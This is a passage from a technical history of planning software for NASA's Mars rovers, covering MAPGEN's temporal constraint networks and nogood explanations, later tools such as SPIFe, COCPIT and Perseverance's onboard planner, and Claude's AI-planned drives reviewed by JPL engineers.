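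The converse is also true, so checking for negative cycles is enough to decide whether a schedule exists. Without a negative cycle, every time point has a shortest path from the reference point, and the length of that path is its latest possible time. Setting every time point to its latest time gives a valid schedule. If an arrow of length *b* runs from *X* to *Y*, one way to reach *Y* is to go to *X* and follow the arrow, so the shortest path to *Y* is at most *b* longer than the shortest path to *X*. The latest time for *Y* is therefore at most *b* after the latest time for *X*, as the arrow requires.

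A negative cycle also identifies a nogood, a set of constraints that can't all hold together. In the example, the nogood consists of the two ends of the window and the two 30-minute gaps, and someone has to relax at least one of them. MAPGEN could display nogoods, but the ones that arose while the program was planning were often too long for users to follow.

The standard Bellman-Ford algorithm finds negative cycles quickly. At worst, its running time is proportional to the number of time points multiplied by the number of constraints, so doubling both makes the check take about four times as long. Simple temporal networks avoid the breakdowns that the Rochester researchers had seen in more expressive programs because they express less. In particular, they can't express a choice between two alternatives.

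### Why some constraints were arbitrary

The constraints in EUROPA's network had different origins, and this affected what the user could do about them.

| Kind | Origin | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model constraint | Definitions of activities, and flight rules | The computer must be on while the rover drives |
| Daily constraint | The scientists' intentions for particular activities | The drive to a certain rock must end before 13:30 |
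| Expedient constraint | A choice that satisfies a rule the network can't express directly | The arm work comes before the drive |

Users could not switch off a model constraint, but they could add, change and delete constraints on particular activities in a separate tool called the Constraint Editor. The developers added this tool because daily constraints varied too much to build in beforehand, and APGEN's screen wasn't suited to entering them.

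MAPGEN used expedient constraints because its network could not express alternatives. The rule against moving the arm during a drive means that either the arm work or the drive must finish before the other starts. MAPGEN had to choose one order and add it to the network as an ordinary constraint. With 20 such pairs of activities, there are 2^20 possible combinations of orders, or just over a million, and each gives a different network. Checking one network is easy, but finding a good combination can take a lot of searching.

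Once MAPGEN had chosen an order, the network enforced it as strictly as it enforced scientific requirements, even though the scientists might have been equally happy with the reverse. An arbitrary choice made early in planning could therefore restrict a later edit.

### Keeping the rest of the plan in place

A flexible plan allows many schedules, but the screen could show only one. Like TRIPS, MAPGEN aimed for minimal perturbation, changing as little as possible when the user made an edit. Always showing the earliest possible times might have made activities all over the plan shift after a small edit.

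To do this, it kept a reference schedule with a preferred time for each time point. The reference schedule only recorded preferences, so it didn't have to be a valid plan. For example, two activities could overlap in it.

The first reference schedule came from start times that the scientists had set. They could, for instance, set every activity to the time of greatest solar power. MAPGEN solved a simplified problem containing only the scientific constraints, and then chose the times closest to the scientists' preferences. Bresina and colleagues give the procedure for choosing times, which in outline works as follows after an edit:

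1. Propagate the new constraint or time through the network.
2. Take one time point and look up its reference time.
3. If the reference time is within the permitted range, use it. If it is too early, use the earliest permitted time, and if it is too late, use the latest.
4. Propagate the effect of that choice.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining time point.
6. Show the result and update the reference schedule.

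Suppose one activity lasts 15 minutes and has a reference start of minute 20, and a second has a reference start of minute 30. At first they may overlap, so both can start at their reference times. Then an edit adds a constraint that the second must wait until the first has finished. The program keeps the first at 20 and finds by propagation that the second can't start before 35. It moves the second from 30 to 35, and nothing else needs to change.

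The result depends on which activity the program considers first. If it began with the second, it would keep that activity at 30 and move the first back to 15 instead. The total movement would be the same.

Taking the time points one at a time doesn't always minimise the total movement, either. Suppose a third activity also has a reference start of 30 and must follow the first, but may overlap the second. Keeping the first at 20 pushes the other two to 35, a total of ten minutes. Moving only the first, from 20 to 15, would have been enough. The procedure was therefore meant to minimise perturbation but didn't guarantee it. It was fast, though, and its effect was easy to understand, since an activity stayed where it was unless something forced it to move.

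When activities couldn't overlap, MAPGEN also used the reference schedule to order them, preferring an order that kept them near their reference times. This gave MAPGEN more control over disruption than TRIPS had after reopening a whole plan, because the reference schedule still guided MAPGEN's search when there were many activities to arrange.

### Moving an activity by hand

Users most often changed a plan by moving an activity to another time. In an ordinary move, which Bresina and colleagues call a constrained move, MAPGEN let the user drag the activity only within its permitted range. When the user dropped it, MAPGEN used the minimal-perturbation procedure to adjust the activities that the move affected.

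In the example with two activities, the first starts at 20 and lasts 15 minutes, and the second starts at 35. Suppose the second must start by 50. The user can then drag the first no later than 35. If the user drops it at 30, the second moves to 45. On the screen, the first activity seems to push the second ahead of it.

A constrained move couldn't put the first activity after the second, even if their order was an arbitrary choice. To reverse the order, the user needed a super-move, which temporarily relaxed the expedient constraints. MAPGEN removed the activity from the plan, along with its component and supporting activities. When the user dropped it at a new time, MAPGEN searched for a plan that placed it as close as possible to that time. If the second activity started at 45 and lasted ten minutes, the user could drop the first at 55, and MAPGEN would record the new order. If the search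 failed, MAPGEN kept the old plan. A super-move couldn't reverse an order that the scientists had required, because that order was a daily constraint.

The user could also un-plan an activity, which moved it to the hopper, a holding area for requested activities that were not in the current plan. For example, a user could move a long panorama there to make room for something else, and later try to fit it back in.

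These operations did much of the repair work that MACPLAN and PASSAT had left to people. MAPGEN corrected the timing of dozens of activities as soon as the user finished a move.

In return, the user had to keep to the rules at every step. EUROPA couldn't propagate limits through a plan that contained a violation, so MAPGEN always kept the underlying plan consistent. Users sometimes wanted to break a rule temporarily, for instance to leave two activities overlapping while they cleared a space for one. The developers designed a way to switch constraints off and on again but never had the chance to build it. The mission also sometimes formally waived a flight rule, and Barrett and colleagues warn that a tool can become much less useful if it doesn't allow for this.

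The added constraints also made small changes "quite painless" and large ones more painful, according to Barrett and colleagues. When one observation had to follow another, the user could slide the first earlier and the second could follow without breaking any rule. In plans that covered more than one sol, moving an observation to another sol usually conflicted with constraints that tied it to its neighbours.

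### Asking the program to plan

MAPGEN broke down requests and enforced constraints constantly in the background, but it searched for a plan only when the user asked. It didn't ask the user for help during the search, as TRAINS-95 did when it couldn't find a route. The user therefore kept the task initiative, and there was hardly any conversation for the program to lead. Within this arrangement, the user could choose how much to leave to the search:

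- *Plan all* left the whole choice of observations, orders and times to the program, which tried to fit in as much science as possible.
- *Plan selected goals* added a set of observations that the user had picked from the hopper to the plan already in place.
- *Place selected goals* took a single activity from the hopper and tried to put it as close as possible to a time that the user had chosen.

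*Plan all* was the closest to conventional automated planning. It fit nearly as many observations as possible into the plan, but staff rarely used it. They could get a similar result by using *plan selected goals* repeatedly, which let them see and adjust the plan after each addition. With *place selected goals*, the user's chosen time was only a preference, so a request for a picture at noon could still succeed if the first available place was at 12:20.

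The user could also combine the commands with manual planning. Because MAPGEN tried to keep activities near their reference times, the user could arrange activities roughly in the hopper, without resolving every conflict, and then have the program turn the arrangement into a valid plan. This resembles sketching in PASSAT, but the user sketched times instead of tasks.

A hidden drawback of building a plan in stages was that MAPGEN didn't enforce an activity's constraints until it tried to add the activity to the plan. By then, it had already chosen the order of other activities without taking those constraints into account.

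For example, suppose MAPGEN has arbitrarily put the arm work before the drive, and the user then asks for a picture that must come after the drive and before the arm work. The picture can't fit, however much free time the sol has, because the arm work would have to come both before and after the drive. The user could fix this with a super-move that puts the arm work after the drive, but only after realising that the order of those two activities was the obstacle.

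### Giving up on difficult activities

All three commands relied on backtracking, in which a program tries one option and, if that leads to a contradiction, returns to an earlier choice and tries another. A complete search will find a plan if one exists, but it may have to rule out every possibility to prove that none does. Ten activities that can't overlap can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Propagation eliminates many of these orders without trying each one, but enough may remain to keep a user waiting.

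MAPGEN therefore limited the effort it would spend on each activity. In simplified form, the search worked as follows:

1. Take the requested activity with the highest priority and add its constraints and supporting activities.
2. Choose an order between it and any activities that it can't overlap, preferring an order that keeps everything near its reference time.
3. Propagate the limits and check that the plan is still consistent.
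4. If it isn't, backtrack and charge the backtrack to the activity that caused the trouble.
5. If the charges exceed the allowance for that activity's priority, reject the activity and continue with the next.

The search used the charges to identify which activities were causing most of the trouble. *MAPGEN*, by Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues, describes how the search could drop a low-priority activity when it seemed to be backtracking without making progress. With only an overall time limit, one awkward observation could have used up all the time and left easier ones unplanned.

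The scientists used five priority levels, and a single activity at one level counted for more than any number at the levels below. Given a choice between one top-priority observation and six at the next level, MAPGEN was supposed to choose the one. This rule was simple for a program to follow, but it didn't allow for the possibility that six good observations might together be worth more than one slightly better one. People had to make that judgement, and they could change the priorities or the plan.

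Because MAPGEN limited the effort it spent on placing each activity, its search was incomplete. It could reject an activity that would have fitted if it had searched longer or made a different choice earlier. The designers of TRIPS had accepted the same weakness in their planner, and in both systems the user could compensate for it. With MAPGEN, the user could un-plan something, move an activity that was in the way, or ask for the rejected one at a particular time.

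A later experiment gives some idea of how well the shortcuts worked. Bresina, Khatib and McGann ran a simplified version of MAPGEN's planner on 500 artificial problems. Each problem had 40 activities to fit between 10:00 and 16:00, with random priorities, durations and preferred times. Considering activities in order of priority worked better than considering them in random order, and the advantage grew as the problems became more overcrowded. It also took almost no extra computing time.

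Keeping activities near a reference schedule was less dependable. It clearly improved the timing when activities lasted at most 500 (apparently seconds), but the benefit dropped sharply when the maximum was 1,500 or more, probably because the schedule became too crowded. With a maximum of 500, 40 activities of random length total about three hours on average, which leaves plenty of room in a six-hour period. With a maximum of 1,500, they total nearly nine hours, so most of the places a displaced activity might move to are already full.

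The experiment also tested a more thorough method, which calculated the best possible times within a finished flexible plan. This took 41% more computing time on average and, again, produced a marked improvement only when the activities were short. MAPGEN's quick procedure therefore probably lost little quality on crowded plans, though the test was artificial and used a specially calculated reference schedule instead of MAPGEN's own. The results also suggest that minimal perturbation protected preferred times least well on the most crowded sols, and the mission deliberately asked for more than each sol could hold.

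## What Mars rover staff did with MAPGEN

MAPGEN could plan a whole sol by itself, but staff rarely used it that way, mainly because the Tactical Activity Planner, who operated the program, had to explain the plan to scientists and engineers at a meeting before anyone could turn it into commands.

### One planning day

During the original mission, each rover sent its data to Earth late in the Martian afternoon and then went to sleep. The staff worked through the Martian night to have new instructions ready when it woke. To stay on Martian time, they got up about 40 minutes later every day, a routine that Barrett and colleagues say nobody could have sustained on a longer mission.

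Engineers first checked the rover's condition while scientists studied the new images and measurements. According to SpaceNews, the scientists then debated choices such as whether to examine a rock with another instrument or drive on. They split into teams to work out the details, then joined the rover engineers for a two-hour meeting to set priorities. The scientists deliberately requested more activities than would fit in one sol.

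The user merged these requests with engineering work, such as testing a heater, and built the plan in MAPGEN. Much of this work was negotiation. *Planning Applications for Three Mars Missions with Ensemble* (Aghevli, Bachmann and colleagues, 2006) describes scientists bargaining over what to cut and trading for more time with the rover on later sols. The user also relied on specialists. In *My first day roving on Mars*, a trainee planner for Opportunity describes working with experts on the instruments, temperatures, communications and driving to decide which pictures to take, where to drive and whether there was enough power.

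At the approval meeting, the user presented the finished plan to scientists and mission specialists, who criticised it and could accept it or ask for small changes. The meeting was one of the mission's safety checks, so the user had to understand the plan, defend it and sign off on it. Other staff then wrote the detailed commands, checked them and sent them to the rover. All of this had to fit into 19.5 hours, and early in the mission the activity plan alone took up to four hours.

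### Why staff rarely used *plan all*

*Plan all* fitted in observations well, but Bresina and colleagues report that its plans tended to lack an intuitive structure, so users found them difficult to explain at the approval meeting. If a scientist asked why her picture came at two o'clock instead of noon, the reason might be a chain of small conflicts involving activities she had never heard of. Early tests had already suggested that a user couldn't analyse a complete automatic plan in the time available.

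*Plan all* also did not account for preferences that nobody had written into the model or the priorities. Scientists had views on which combinations of cuts would do the least harm. Staff also cared about how the rover used its energy over the sol and how hard the plan would be to turn into commands. A plan with one extra picture could therefore be worse overall, and MAPGEN could not detect this. The Rochester researchers had predicted the same difficulty for freight planning.

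Staff preferred to add a few observations at a time with *plan selected goals* rather than use *plan all*. The finished plan was similar either way, so the main benefit was that users understood it, because they had seen each group go in and corrected anything that looked wrong. The developers gave no counts of how often staff used each command. Their account is still convincing, because they had built *plan all* and had no obvious reason to play down its use.

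Working in stages also gave the user a complete plan at almost any time, which made late changes and what-if questions practical. If a scientist asked at the approval meeting whether another panorama would fit, the user could move a less important observation to the hopper, ask MAPGEN to add the panorama and check the effect on energy use. With APGEN alone, the user would have had to fix every rule violation by hand. According to a description of MAPGEN quoted by SpaceNews, users could revise a plan many times.

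Some late changes were still difficult because they required going back to an earlier program. Aghevli and colleagues explain that staff moved the plan from one program to the next by translating files, and most translations worked in only one direction.

### The estimated gain in science

By one estimate, MAPGEN increased science return by 20–40% over the manual approach that NASA used for Mars Pathfinder. The estimate is subjective, and the comparison is weak. Pathfinder landed in 1997 with a single, much smaller rover and different instruments, so the effect of the planning software can't be separated from the effects of these other differences.

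APGEN without the automated planner would have been a better baseline, since MAPGEN's developers had to build on it anyway. A controlled comparison would have needed two equally trained groups working on the same requests with the same deadline, one using MAPGEN and the other using APGEN alone. It would have had to cover many sols, including crowded ones, because either group might fit everything in on a quiet sol.

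Somebody would also have had to decide how to score the plans. Counting observations would have favoured *plan all*, whose results staff didn't want. It would have been fairer to ask scientists to rate the plans without telling them which program had produced each one. The nearly 2,000 plans staff made in the first two years or so would have provided plenty of test material, but the few trained users had two rovers to run.

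MAPGEN probably increased the science return, because it automated repairs that people would otherwise have made by hand under pressure. But the available evidence can't show whether the gain was closer to 5% or 40%.

### Task, control and awareness

In *Seven Aspects of Mixed-Initiative Reasoning*, Tecuci, Boicu and Cox (2007) proposed comparing mixed-initiative assistants under seven headings. Bresina and Morris (2007) discussed MAPGEN under three of them, task, control and awareness, in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*, published in the same issue of *AI Magazine*. Roughly, task covers how the person and the program divide the work, control covers who decides what happens next, and awareness covers how well each can follow what the other is doing.

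The task was divided fairly clearly between MAPGEN, which kept the constraints satisfied, and people, who judged whether the plan was any good. It was also clear who had control, since the user started every search.

The weak point was awareness, because MAPGEN lacked many of the preferences that mattered to staff, and users couldn't see many of the reasons for what it did. In particular, the screen, inherited from APGEN, didn't show the expedient constraints, such as MAPGEN's arbitrary choices of order.

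Specialists in human-computer interaction studied the rover staff at work for 90 days. Drawing on that study and on users' feedback, Aghevli and colleagues warn that it can be very disconcerting when activities jump around for no apparent reason, even if the program is correcting a plan that breaks a rule. Minimal perturbation made such jumps smaller but didn't explain them. In *The design of efficient ground software tools*, McCurdy, Pyrzak and Vera (2006) present the mission's planning software as sound technology that suffered from a lack of attention to how people would use it.

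### Explanations that only the developers read

Users most needed an explanation when MAPGEN blocked an action, such as adding an activity or dragging one past a certain time. Bresina and colleagues call the need for better explanations the clearest lesson of the mission. They thought good explanations would have helped greatly in both training and daily work.

MAPGEN could provide only a nogood, the set of conflicting constraints. Users found nogoods helpful in the Constraint Editor, which contained only the scientists' own constraints on whole activities. But nogoods that arose during planning could involve hundreds of constraints, so only the developers used them, to find faults in the program.

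Nogoods were so long partly because staff added observations in groups, and the constraints on each new group often clashed with orderings that MAPGEN had already chosen. Activities were also broken into smaller parts, which made nogoods longer. For example, the duration of a spectrometer reading came from separate constraints on moving the arm, switching the instrument on, taking the measurement and switching it off. If the total duration contributed to a conflict, the nogood included all of those constraints.

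*Explanations and Recommendations for Temporal Inconsistencies* (Bresina and Morris, 2006) describes a case from the mission. The user wanted to add a long reading with the rover's X-ray spectrometer, which had to come before one already in the plan. After that came a reading with the Mössbauer spectrometer, another instrument on the arm. MAPGEN had earlier ordered the plan so that the rover would switch on the Mössbauer spectrometer before a scheduled radio contact with an orbiter. The times below come from the constraints in the nogood.

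| Part of the plan | Time |
|---|---|
| New X-ray reading | 8 h 39 min |
| X-ray reading already in the plan | 8 h 11 min |
| Moving the arm, switching on the Mössbauer spectrometer and a required gap | 11 min |
| Total needed before the radio contact | 17 h 1 min |
| Time available before the radio contact | 12 h 28 min |

The plan was about four and a half hours too short for this sequence. This is easy to see in the table but harder to see in the original nogood, which had 49 links. It still had 30 after Bresina and Morris translated it into a simpler model of the rover's activities.

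### Making nogoods ten times shorter

In their 2005 account of MAPGEN's shortcomings, Bresina and colleagues described two steps for compressing a nogood:

1. Replace the internal parts of an activity with its total duration. In the example, nine links describe the new X-ray reading from start to finish, and they become a single statement that it takes at least 8 hours 39 minutes.
2. Combine these durations with the scientists' constraints on order, since the user should already know both. The two X-ray readings and the start of the Mössbauer reading would become one block of about 16 hours 54 minutes.

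The orders that MAPGEN had chosen remain separate, because they are the ones the user can't see. The two steps typically made a nogood about ten times shorter. In the 2006 example, combining low-level links alone reduced 30 links to nine.

A tenfold reduction doesn't always make a nogood readable, since one with 300 constraints would still have about 30. The remaining constraints were also the hardest to follow, because a chain of MAPGEN's ordering decisions could run through much of the plan and connect activities that had little to do with the one the user wanted to add.

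Bresina and colleagues considered replacing each such chain with one statement about the activities at its two ends. But the user might find that statement just as mysterious, so the researchers proposed letting the user expand any part of the summary to see the details. A plan could also contain several nogoods. Choosing the easiest one to understand might require finding them all, and their number can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

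### From an explanation to a way out

Bresina and Morris turned the compressed nogood into a short explanation with two parts. In the example, the first part was that the existing X-ray reading would have to start at least 31,159 seconds after the beginning of the plan to leave room for the new one. The second was that it currently couldn't start later than 14,794 seconds after the beginning, because MAPGEN had put the Mössbauer spectrometer before the radio contact. The explanation identified this hidden ordering decision, though the times would probably have been easier to read in hours and minutes.

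The program also recommended what to do. It looked for pairs of activities in the nogood that couldn't overlap, because MAPGEN might be able to reverse their order. There were two pairs:

- the existing X-ray reading and the Mössbauer reading
- the Mössbauer reading and the radio contact

The program then looked for a small set of activities that included at least one from each pair. The Mössbauer reading alone was enough. The program recommended un-planning it, adding the new X-ray reading and then using MAPGEN to put the Mössbauer reading back. MAPGEN moved the Mössbauer reading to after the radio contact, and everything fitted with no observation lost.

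The recommendation could fail, because the program didn't test it first and a new conflict might appear elsewhere in the plan. Bresina and Morris deliberately left the testing to the user, because they wanted the user to keep the initiative and thought that dealing with conflicts one at a time would help the user understand the plan. If the first recommendation failed, the second was to temporarily remove all the orderings MAPGEN had chosen and move the activities apart by hand.

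The method explained only conflicts that arose as soon as an activity's constraints came into force, which seemed to be a common source of confusion. It didn't explain why an activity couldn't go at the time a user had chosen, or why the search had failed after trying every possible place. It ran in a separate version of MAPGEN, on problems adapted from the mission. When Bresina and Morris described it, they had not yet tested whether users understood the explanations. They noted that potential users were few and busy running missions.

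### What users asked for and lacked

Aghevli et al. recall a colleague's joke that the best way to develop mission software is to fly the mission first and write the software afterwards, because by then the requirements are known. The rover staff had now flown a mission and could say what was missing from their software.

| What users wanted | Example | What they had |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences as well as hard limits | Take the reading between 10:00 and 15:00, as near to noon as possible | Hard limits, and a limited way to set preferred start times |
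| Temporary rule violations | Let two activities overlap while making room for one | A program that always kept the underlying plan consistent |
| Locking part of a plan | Leave everything after 14:00 as it is | A way to fix individual activities at set times |
| Answers to trade-off questions | What would have to go to allow a longer drive? | Trial and error |

Users could approximate a preference by changing hard limits. To get a reading near noon, for example, they could first require it between 11:30 and 12:30 and widen the limits if it didn't fit. But doing this for dozens of activities took too long.

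Even if scientists could have entered all their preferences, MAPGEN would have needed a rule for combining them. Suppose one schedule scores 5, 5 and 5 out of ten on three preferences, and another scores 9, 9 and 3. The first is better if the goal is to maximize the lowest score, but the second is better if the goal is to maximize the total, by 21 to 15. Bresina and colleagues were working on methods for both rules, among others. But choosing between the rules means deciding how to share the rover, which the scientists were used to settling by negotiation.

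Aghevli and colleagues concluded that users must be able to overrule the planner, because staff might waive a rule or find a mistake in the program's model.

Locking would have let users decide how far the effects of a change could spread. Users could already fix single activities in place, and did so for communications with Earth and some science observations, but they also wanted to protect a whole period or group of activities. MAPGEN was designed to move activities as little as possible, but only the user knew that the scientists had spent an hour agreeing on the afternoon's plan and wouldn't want to reopen it.

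The trade-off questions arose because there were more requests than would fit into one sol. Users wanted to know which parts of a panorama would fit if the whole one didn't, or what they would have to shorten to add another picture. To find out with MAPGEN, they had to try one change after another. The developers also considered presenting several clearly different plans, and began extending Karen Myers's earlier work on planners that take advice.

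### How staff had simplified the work by 2009

The rovers lasted far longer than the 90 sols NASA had expected, and staff eventually moved to weekday shifts on Earth time. They then had to produce commands within ten hours, often for two or three sols at once. They coped partly by doing more of the planning before they opened MAPGEN.

The main addition was a skeleton plan in an Excel spreadsheet. Staff entered the times for communication and the expected solar energy, then adjusted the length of broad blocks such as "remote sensing" until the energy use was acceptable. This often took less than 15 minutes per sol. The skeleton plan also showed the scientists how much they could request before they chose their observations. When staff needed a different block of time, they changed the spreadsheet and checked the energy use again.

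Planning activities for a single sol had once taken up to four hours. With skeleton plans, staff could often plan as many as three sols in less than 45 minutes. Barrett and colleagues attribute the speedup to months of experience, which had shown staff the features that most plans had in common. They also concluded that a tool's interface should be as simple as the task allows, because using the full activity planner for a rough early plan had wasted time.

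By 2009, staff usually arranged the science activities one after another within the blocks from the skeleton plan. Most of the time, the work in MAPGEN had become "a simple plan inspection process". This routine probably made plans easier to explain, since everyone at the approval meeting had seen the same basic structure many times.

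## Later Mars planning tools and the drives planned by Claude

Staff rarely used MAPGEN's automated planning, as NASA's Ames Research Center (2013) noted in a lecture. The interface for the next rover, Curiosity, which landed in 2012, warned staff when they broke rules but did not stop them. Perseverance, which landed in 2021, brought back automatic scheduling, and since October 2023 the rover has revised its own timetable on Mars.

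| Tool | Constraints | Who decides | How staff learn the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPGEN (Spirit and Opportunity) | Enforced during every edit | The user, who can ask for a search | Nogoods, mostly too long to read |
| MSLICE (Curiosity) | Flagged | The user, who can accept a fix or waive the rule | Warnings that point to the activities at fault |
| COCPIT and Copilot (Perseverance, on Earth) | COCPIT flags, Copilot enforces | Staff choose activities and limits, Copilot chooses times | Crosscheck, a program that lists the conflicting constraints |
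| Onboard planner (Perseverance, on Mars) | Enforced | The rover's software chooses times within the staff's limits | A record of what the rover did, available afterwards |

### Warnings instead of barriers

Bresina and Morris explain that lessons from MAPGEN influenced the design of MSLICE, one of a family of NASA planning tools called SPIFe. In *Scheduling and Planning Interface for Exploration (SPIFe)*, Aghevli, Bencomo and McCurdy give the family's main principle: no automated planner should force a decision on the user.

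A SPIFe user can drag an activity to any time, even if the move breaks a rule. The program checks the plan after each edit, marks violations on the timeline and can highlight the activities that caused them. A panel called the Plan Advisor lists the problems and offers common fixes. For harder problems, the user can run an automated planner and undo its changes. For the Phoenix lander in 2008, that planner was EUROPA. It had blocked forbidden moves in MAPGEN, but in SPIFe it repaired violations only when the user asked.

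The user can also waive a violation and record the reason, which stays with the plan. Aghevli and colleagues observe that staff usually accepted a violation because the program's model had a mistake or gap, not because they were making a special exception. Nobody had time to correct the model during a planning day.

In return, users had to deal with the warnings themselves or ask for help, much as they did with MACPLAN and PASSAT. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes the Plan Advisor as a response to feedback from the Spirit and Opportunity mission, and says that Curiosity's staff only occasionally use the interface's features for planning with constraints.

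### One shared plan for Perseverance

Perseverance's staff use COCPIT, a web program that grew out of another tool from the SPIFe team. Deliz, Connell and colleagues explain in *COCPIT* that staff on earlier missions shared screens, asked each other aloud for changes and merged separate copies of the plan. In COCPIT, everyone edits one plan at the same time. Instrument specialists change the settings of their own activities, while a few users control the overall timing and can lock the plan after the final review.

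COCPIT uses a temporal constraint network to warn staff about conflicts. For example, if someone lengthens a drive so that the pictures after it no longer fit before a radio contact, a warning appears on the timeline. A second program, Copilot, then chooses the exact start times and adds the heating and waking periods that the activities need. Copilot leaves out any activity it can't place without breaking a constraint.

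Copilot's method is much simpler than MAPGEN's. Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020), in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, describe a scheduler that takes activities in order of priority and never moves one that it has already placed:

1. For each constraint on the activity, find the periods in which the constraint would hold for the activity's full length.
2. Keep only the periods that satisfy all the constraints.
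3. Within those periods, look for a start time that leaves enough energy and allows for heating and for the rover's sleep.
4. Place the activity there, or leave it out if no such time exists.

The scheduler doesn't backtrack because its method had to run on the rover, where it would have several thousand times less computing power than on a typical laptop. JPL used the same method on Earth so that staff would know how the rover would behave.

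When Copilot leaves out an activity, Crosscheck identifies the constraints responsible. Suppose a 30-minute panorama must take place between 12:00 and 14:00 and after a drive that ends at 13:45. Either constraint alone leaves enough time, but together they leave only 15 minutes. Crosscheck tests the kinds of constraint one at a time, then in pairs, then in threes, until it finds a combination that leaves no valid time for the activity. On realistic plans, it never needed more than three. Here it would report the time window and the link to the drive, and staff could widen the window or try to end the drive sooner.

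Crosscheck also finds the point at which higher-priority activities first crowded out the one that failed. If the 64th activity fails, Crosscheck tries scheduling it after only the first 32. If it fits, the obstacle comes later in the list; if it doesn't, the obstacle is among those 32. Crosscheck keeps halving the list this way and finds the obstacle in about six runs.

Crosscheck's explanations are much shorter than MAPGEN's nogoods, largely because Copilot has already fixed the times of the higher-priority activities, so Crosscheck only has to explain why one more activity won't fit around them. Crosscheck doesn't explain why the drive ended so late, so staff have to trace that themselves by looking at the schedule as it stood at each step.

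JPL tested Crosscheck with its future users every week. Agrawal and colleagues report that in most cases users could tell what to change from the notes alone, though they give no counts. People without a scheduling background found terms such as "valid interval" unfamiliar. Unlike Bresina and Morris's prototype for MAPGEN, Crosscheck didn't yet recommend specific changes.

### A rover that reschedules itself

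Even a good schedule from Earth wastes time if its predicted durations are too long. Agrawal and colleagues cite data from Curiosity, whose activities took on average 28% less time than predicted. At that rate, an activity with a 60-minute slot finishes after about 43 minutes, and the rover waits for the next fixed start time. Waiting drains Perseverance's battery, because staying awake uses more power than its generator supplies.

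Since 5 October 2023, Perseverance has usually received a list of activities with limits on when each may happen, instead of a fixed timetable. In *Simple Planner on Mars2020*, Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025) give the example of remote observations that must take place between 11:30 and 13:30, a drive that must follow them, and pictures that must follow the drive. The onboard planner makes a new schedule when the rover wakes up or when an activity fails, ends early or ends late. If the observations finish 15 minutes early, the drive can start sooner.

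Nobody on Earth can check the final schedule before the rover carries it out. Staff control it beforehand by choosing activities and setting limits. JPL originally thought it would have to simulate the many ways a sol might unfold. According to Hazelrig and colleagues, it settled on simulating the most likely one, because the limits on timing, heating and overlapping activities leave the rover few real alternatives.

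JPL also introduced the planner gradually. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Waldram, 2025) compares the first stage to an accordion, because activities could start early or late but had to stay in order. Later the planner could reorder activities and add optional ones if time and energy allowed. JPL told scientists that the planner would adjust times, but the scientists would still control what each activity did and when it was allowed to happen.

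The planner usually starts an activity as early as it can rather than searching for the best schedule, even when waiting for a warmer hour would save energy on heating. Hazelrig and colleagues found that this surprised people who expected the rover to make smarter choices, so they trained staff to expect it. A predictable planner is probably more useful here than a slightly more efficient one, because staff have to choose limits without seeing the resulting schedule.

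The planner may drop an activity with a narrow time window if its heating takes longer than expected. According to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025), COCPIT addresses this by adding a helper activity that starts 20 minutes before any heated activity with less than 15 minutes of flexibility. The helper wakes and warms the rover early enough, but uses extra energy.

Afterwards, staff can open a copy of the plan with its times updated to match what the rover did, and a dashboard shows how the schedule evolved during the sol. These tools help staff understand the planner's behaviour, but only once it is too late to change that sol's plan. Connell and colleagues say that agreeing on the new process and earning people's trust was often harder than developing the software.

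### How well the onboard planner has worked

By December 2025 the planner had run the rover for more than 700 sols and revised the schedule 16 times a day on average, according to Chien's 2026 talk, also called *Trusted AI on Mars*. Waldram counted 25 incident reports connected with the new system by early 2025, out of 159 for the whole mission since the planner took over. Six involved failed activities. Far more of the problems were caught on Earth than on Mars, and none led the mission to abandon the planner.

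The rover's science productivity has risen by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026). Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, credit the planner with reducing wasted time and energy. The productivity figure is easier to believe than the MAPGEN estimate because it concerns a single rover.

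Optional activities probably account for part of the increase. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96% of the optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the activities that staff had definitely scheduled. One was a film of dust devils, which the rover made two hours earlier than planned, when they were easier to see. Chien thought the planner helped science more by saving energy than by adding activities, since the rover then needs fewer sols just to recharge.

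The effect on the staff's working day is less clear. Waldram reported an average planning shift of 6.5 hours in early 2025, which is far shorter than on the early rovers but longer than the five hours the mission had aimed for. Shared editing and better software for writing commands could also explain much of the improvement.

### How Claude planned two drives

None of these programs chose the rover's path across the ground. Human drivers did that by marking waypoints, places where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. In December 2025 JPL gave part of this job to Claude, a language model from the company Anthropic that can also interpret images. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, as JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports. Together with Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars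 Rover Drive*, it gives the following picture of the process:

1. JPL's engineers gathered data and experience from years of driving the rover and supplied them to Claude through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.
2. Claude studied images from HiRISE, a camera orbiting Mars, together with data on the slope of the ground. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples.
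3. It joined ten-metre segments into a continuous path with waypoints.
4. It criticised its own route and revised the waypoints.
5. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that NASA first developed for Spirit and Opportunity.
6. Engineers ran the commands through a simulation of the rover, which checked more than 500,000 variables.
7. They reviewed the route, made some changes and sent the plan to Mars.
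8. The rover followed the route, using its own software to avoid obstacles.

The simulation tested whether the commands would work with the rover's software, predicted the rover's positions and checked for hazards. Despite its many variables, it couldn't account for terrain missing from its data. Claude's criticism of its own route had a similar limit because Claude hadn't seen the pictures taken from the ground.

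Anthropic describes only one correction in detail. The route went through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. The rover's cameras showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images, so the drivers divided the route there more precisely than Claude had. Sand can trap a rover permanently, as it did Spirit in 2009. Anthropic calls the engineers' changes minor, and the rest of the route needed little work.

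The mission's drivers also planned the beginning of the second drive, using the rover's pictures of the ground ahead, as a map in NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* shows. JPL's announcement is therefore too strong in describing the AI as creating a route "without the input of human route planners". Claude did most of the route planning, and people supplied guidance, part of the route and corrections.

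### What the rover decided for itself

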